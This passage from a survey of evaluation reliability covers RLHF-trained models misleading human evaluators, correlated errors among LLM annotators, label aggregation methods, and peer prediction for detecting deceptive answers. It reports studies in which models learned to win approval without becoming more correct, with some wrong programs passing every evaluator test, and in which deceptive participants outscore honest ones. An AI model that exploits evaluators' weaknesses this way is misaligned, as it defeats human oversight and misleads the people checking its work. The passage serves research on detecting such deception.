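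In the first task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people recruited through Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests on it. The evaluators earned more for correct decisions and didn't know which version of the model they were judging. Each task used 250 questions, and nobody saw the same question twice.

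The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. They had too little human feedback to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the programming model when its programs passed the two simplest tests available.

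The table shows how often the evaluators were wrong overall, and how often they approved an answer when both versions of the model had got the question wrong.

| Task and reward | Error rate before | Error rate after | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
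| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 points but barely changed how often the model was right. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than a coin flip after training. They seem to have been just as careful, since they used the full three minutes for both versions of the question-answering model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often.

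Two correlations that Wen and colleagues report for programming suggest that the evaluators made the same mistakes, which these error rates alone can't show. The evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.49 with the programs' actual correctness and at 0.63 with one another. If their errors had been independent, the correlation between two evaluators would have been 0.49² = 0.24. Their errors probably overlapped because they all relied on a few simple tests. Some of the trained model's incorrect programs passed every one of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote.

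This is good evidence that human feedback can train a model to exploit people's weaknesses. But the models had only about 7 billion parameters, the time limits were short, and the programming reward was designed to imitate the evaluators' habits. The increase in errors is also less certain for programming (p = 0.049, with only ten evaluators) than for question answering (p = 0.003). Researchers later used the question-answering model to test a method for detecting misleading answers, described in the last part of this section.

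### Correlated errors in language models

Many projects now use language models as annotators, often several from different companies in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kohli measured how many independent annotators the group was worth, using a formula from survey statistics:

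$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of annotators and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two annotators' errors. On the first dataset the correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.39 = 2.6. For the annotators who misread the rule, the correlation is 0.64, so three of them are equivalent to 1.3 independent annotators, and any number of them to at most 1.6.

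The table shows the results on four sets of 1,000 items. In the first two, the task is to decide whether one statement follows from another. In AlphaNLI, it is to choose which of two explanations fits a story better, and in RewardBench, which of two AI answers is better. The last column is Kohli's estimate of how accurate the majority vote would have been if the models' errors had been independent.

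| Dataset | Independent annotators | Best single model | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 70.7% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 77.6% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 89.5% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the nine models all agreed on the label for each of 319 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

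For the first three datasets, the "correct" label is the majority choice of 100 people, and many of the items are ambiguous. Some of the models' shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. A mistake that most people make would also count as correct. The RewardBench result is more convincing because its answers don't come from such a vote. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent annotators, but that comparison favours people because human votes determined the answer key.

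Mixing models from different companies helped very little. The errors of two models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different companies. The pair with the highest correlation, 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten models with publicly available weights were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and that model family, prompt style and training seed did not explain the shared errors.

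Despite this, some projects treat unanimous labels from models as correct. In *IFRS Compliance Verification*, Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three models judge whether passages in company accounts satisfied particular accounting rules. They kept the 11,161 labels on which the models were unanimous and sent the other cases to human analysts. If 9% of the unanimous labels were wrong, as on MNLI, the dataset would contain about 1,000 mistakes that no analyst had looked for. The actual number could be higher or lower, because the task is different and three models agree by chance more often than nine do. On the cases sent to analysts, the models' majority vote scored about four points below the best single model.

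People and models also find the same items difficult. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. They were doctoral students in the field and labelled the texts themselves. They also had 13 models label the texts, and 165 crowd workers label 20 each. The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha. The last column leaves out the oldest model, which did worse.

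| Studies | Between the three researchers | Between a model and the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven with lower agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

Crowd workers agreed with the researchers less than the models did. Both crowd workers and models disagreed among themselves more on the texts that divided the researchers. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that ambiguous texts and instructions cause much of the disagreement, and that a model isn't necessarily wrong when it differs from a person. When they clarified the instructions for one study, agreement among the researchers (alpha) rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models came close to that level.

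This is good evidence that recent models can replace crowd workers if the goal is to match careful human readers, but not that either group is accurate. It also suggests that adding people to a group of models may help less than it seems, because people and models tend to struggle with the same items.

### When the minority is probably right

Shared errors can also make a method produce the wrong label, even if it is given every annotator's true accuracy. Suppose the three annotators who misread the rule all answer "yes" on an item, while the fourth, who understood it, answers "no". Suppose also that "yes" and "no" are correct equally often across items.

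If the true label is "no", the three annotators are all wrong with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1³ = 0.201 and the fourth is right with probability 0.9, which gives 0.181. If the true label is "yes", the three are all right with probability 0.8 × 0.9³ = 0.583 and the fourth is wrong with probability 0.1, which gives 0.058. The probability of "yes" is therefore 0.058/(0.058 + 0.181) = 24%, so "no" is the better label.

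A method that assumes independence would treat each annotator's label as separate evidence. Given the annotators' true accuracies of 72%, 72%, 72% and 90%, it would put the probability of "yes", the wrong label, at 65%. Given the accuracies estimated from agreement, 92% for each of the first three and 71% for the fourth, it would put that probability above 99%.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives a more extreme example with three annotators. The correct probability of one label is 3.8%, but assuming independence gives 96.8%. The example is less realistic, however, because two of the annotators are usually wrong.

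They also prove that the problem can persist with any number of annotators, even if each is better than chance. In their construction, annotators lean mildly towards "no" when the true label is "no". When the true label is "yes", they vote together much more strongly, usually for "yes" but sometimes for "no". A very one-sided vote for "no" therefore suggests that the true label is "yes". As annotators are added, the best method's error rate falls towards zero, but a method that assumes independence still misreads every such vote.

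Their own method adds a term for each pair of annotators, which measures how strongly the two tend to vote together for each true label. With six language models as annotators, it beat a weighted vote that assumes independence on all three tasks:

| Task | Weighted vote | Method with pair terms |
|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 72% | 79% |
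| Is a summary correct? | 61% | 68% |

The method learns these terms from unlabelled votes, so it can correct for shared errors only if they leave a recognisable pattern. The three annotators who misread the rule leave no such pattern, because annotators who are really 92% accurate could produce the same votes.

### What follows without assuming independence

Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues (2020), in *Algebraic Ground Truth Inference*, show by counting that no general solution exists. Three annotators can answer a yes-or-no item in eight ways. The shares of items with each combination add up to 100%, so they provide seven independent numbers. A full description of the annotators needs 15:

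- the share of items that are truly "yes" (1 number);
- each annotator's accuracy on "yes" items and on "no" items (6);
- the correlation between each pair's errors for each true label (6);
- the three-way correlation for each true label (2).

If errors are independent, the last eight numbers are zero and the equations have one solution besides the mirror solution. If errors may be dependent, adding annotators doesn't help, because there are still about twice as many unknowns as equations.

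Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues treat impossible answers, such as an accuracy above 100%, as a warning that the annotators' errors are not independent. But the equations can also produce plausible answers when errors are not independent. For example, they give the annotators who misread the rule an accuracy of 92%.

Some conclusions need no assumption about errors. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) lists every result that is logically consistent with the answers an annotator gave. Suppose an annotator labels ten items "yes" or "no". Before we see the answers, there are 286 possible combinations of how many items are truly "yes", how many of those the annotator got right, and how many "no" items they got right. If the annotator answered "yes" four times and "no" six times, only 35 combinations remain, because zero to four of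 the "yes" answers could be right, and zero to six of the "no" answers.

The possibilities narrow further if the organiser knows that eight of the ten items are truly "yes". At most two of the six "no" answers can then be right, which leaves only three combinations, with two, four or six correct answers in total. The annotator's accuracy is therefore at most 60%, whatever caused the errors.

Disagreement between annotators also limits how accurate they can both be. If two people disagree on three of ten yes-or-no items, exactly one of them is right on each of those three. Together they have at most 17 correct answers out of 20, so at least one of them got eight or fewer right.

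The same reasoning applies to the three annotators who misread the rule. They disagree on 21.6% of items, and one or two of them are right on each of those. Their average accuracy must therefore be between 7.2% and 92.8%. This range contains the true value of 72%, but it is too wide to be much use.

Corrada-Emmanuel uses such limits to build an alarm for annotators who fall below a required accuracy. In one test, GPT-4 and the researchers who created the MT-Bench dataset compared 25 pairs of AI answers, choosing the first, the second or a tie. GPT-4 chose the second answer 18 times, and the researchers chose it 10 times. Whatever the mix of true labels, at least one of the two must have been less than about 46% accurate on at least one label, so an alarm set to any higher threshold would have gone off.

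GPT-4 was only about 14% accurate on ties when judged against other human experts, so the alarm detected a real problem but greatly understated it. It also couldn't show which annotator was at fault. If both annotators had made the same mistakes, their answers would have given the alarm less evidence of a problem.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction pays annotators for answers that help to predict other people's answers. The idea is that honest answers carry information about the truth, and so about what other honest people will say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models:

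1. Several models, called participants, answer the same question.
2. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of participant $t$'s answer $A_t$.
3. The expert sees participant $s$'s answer $A_s$ and estimates the probability of $A_t$ again.
4. Participant $s$ receives a score of $\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t)$, which is positive if $A_s$ made $A_t$ easier to predict.
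5. The calculation repeats for every pair of participants and every expert, and each participant's scores are combined.

The expert doesn't need to know the correct answer, but it has to report its probabilities honestly. Qiu and colleagues also assume that all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how answers relate to one another. Under these assumptions, nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest, and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. A second theorem drops the assumption of shared beliefs but requires large, diverse groups of participants and experts. Neither theorem covers participants who coordinate their lies.

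In one experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on deceptive answers, then used peer prediction scores to choose better and worse answers for further training. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

Small experts were often better than large ones at detecting deception. The researchers suggest this is because a weak expert can't work out the answer alone and so has to rely more on what the participants write. They found a similar pattern with the question-answering model that Wen and colleagues trained, using the model it was based on as the honest participant.

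A high score is weaker evidence that an answer is correct. The correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. Averaging over whole subjects raised the overall correlation to 0.50, but the correlation was close to zero for the humanities and negative for general knowledge.

Peer prediction can also fail if too many participants deceive. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter model as the expert, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest answers usually still scored higher, though results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

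An honest shared mistake can survive even when all the assumptions hold, because the theorems define honesty as reporting what one believes. Suppose an expert knows how often the three annotators who misread the rule agree. Before seeing any answers, it gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 50% each. After seeing one annotator's answer, it gives the same answer from another annotator a probability of 85.6%. Using natural logarithms, the average score is

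$$0.856 \ln\frac{0.856}{0.5} + 0.144 \ln\frac{0.144}{0.5} = 0.28$$

Independent annotators who are 90% accurate on every item agree less often, 82% of the time, and score only 0.22. If one of the three discovers the mistake and answers those items correctly, that annotator's accuracy rises from 72% to 92%. But that annotator now agrees with each of the others on only 65.6% of items, and their average score falls from 0.28 to −0.08 if the expert's probabilities stay the same.
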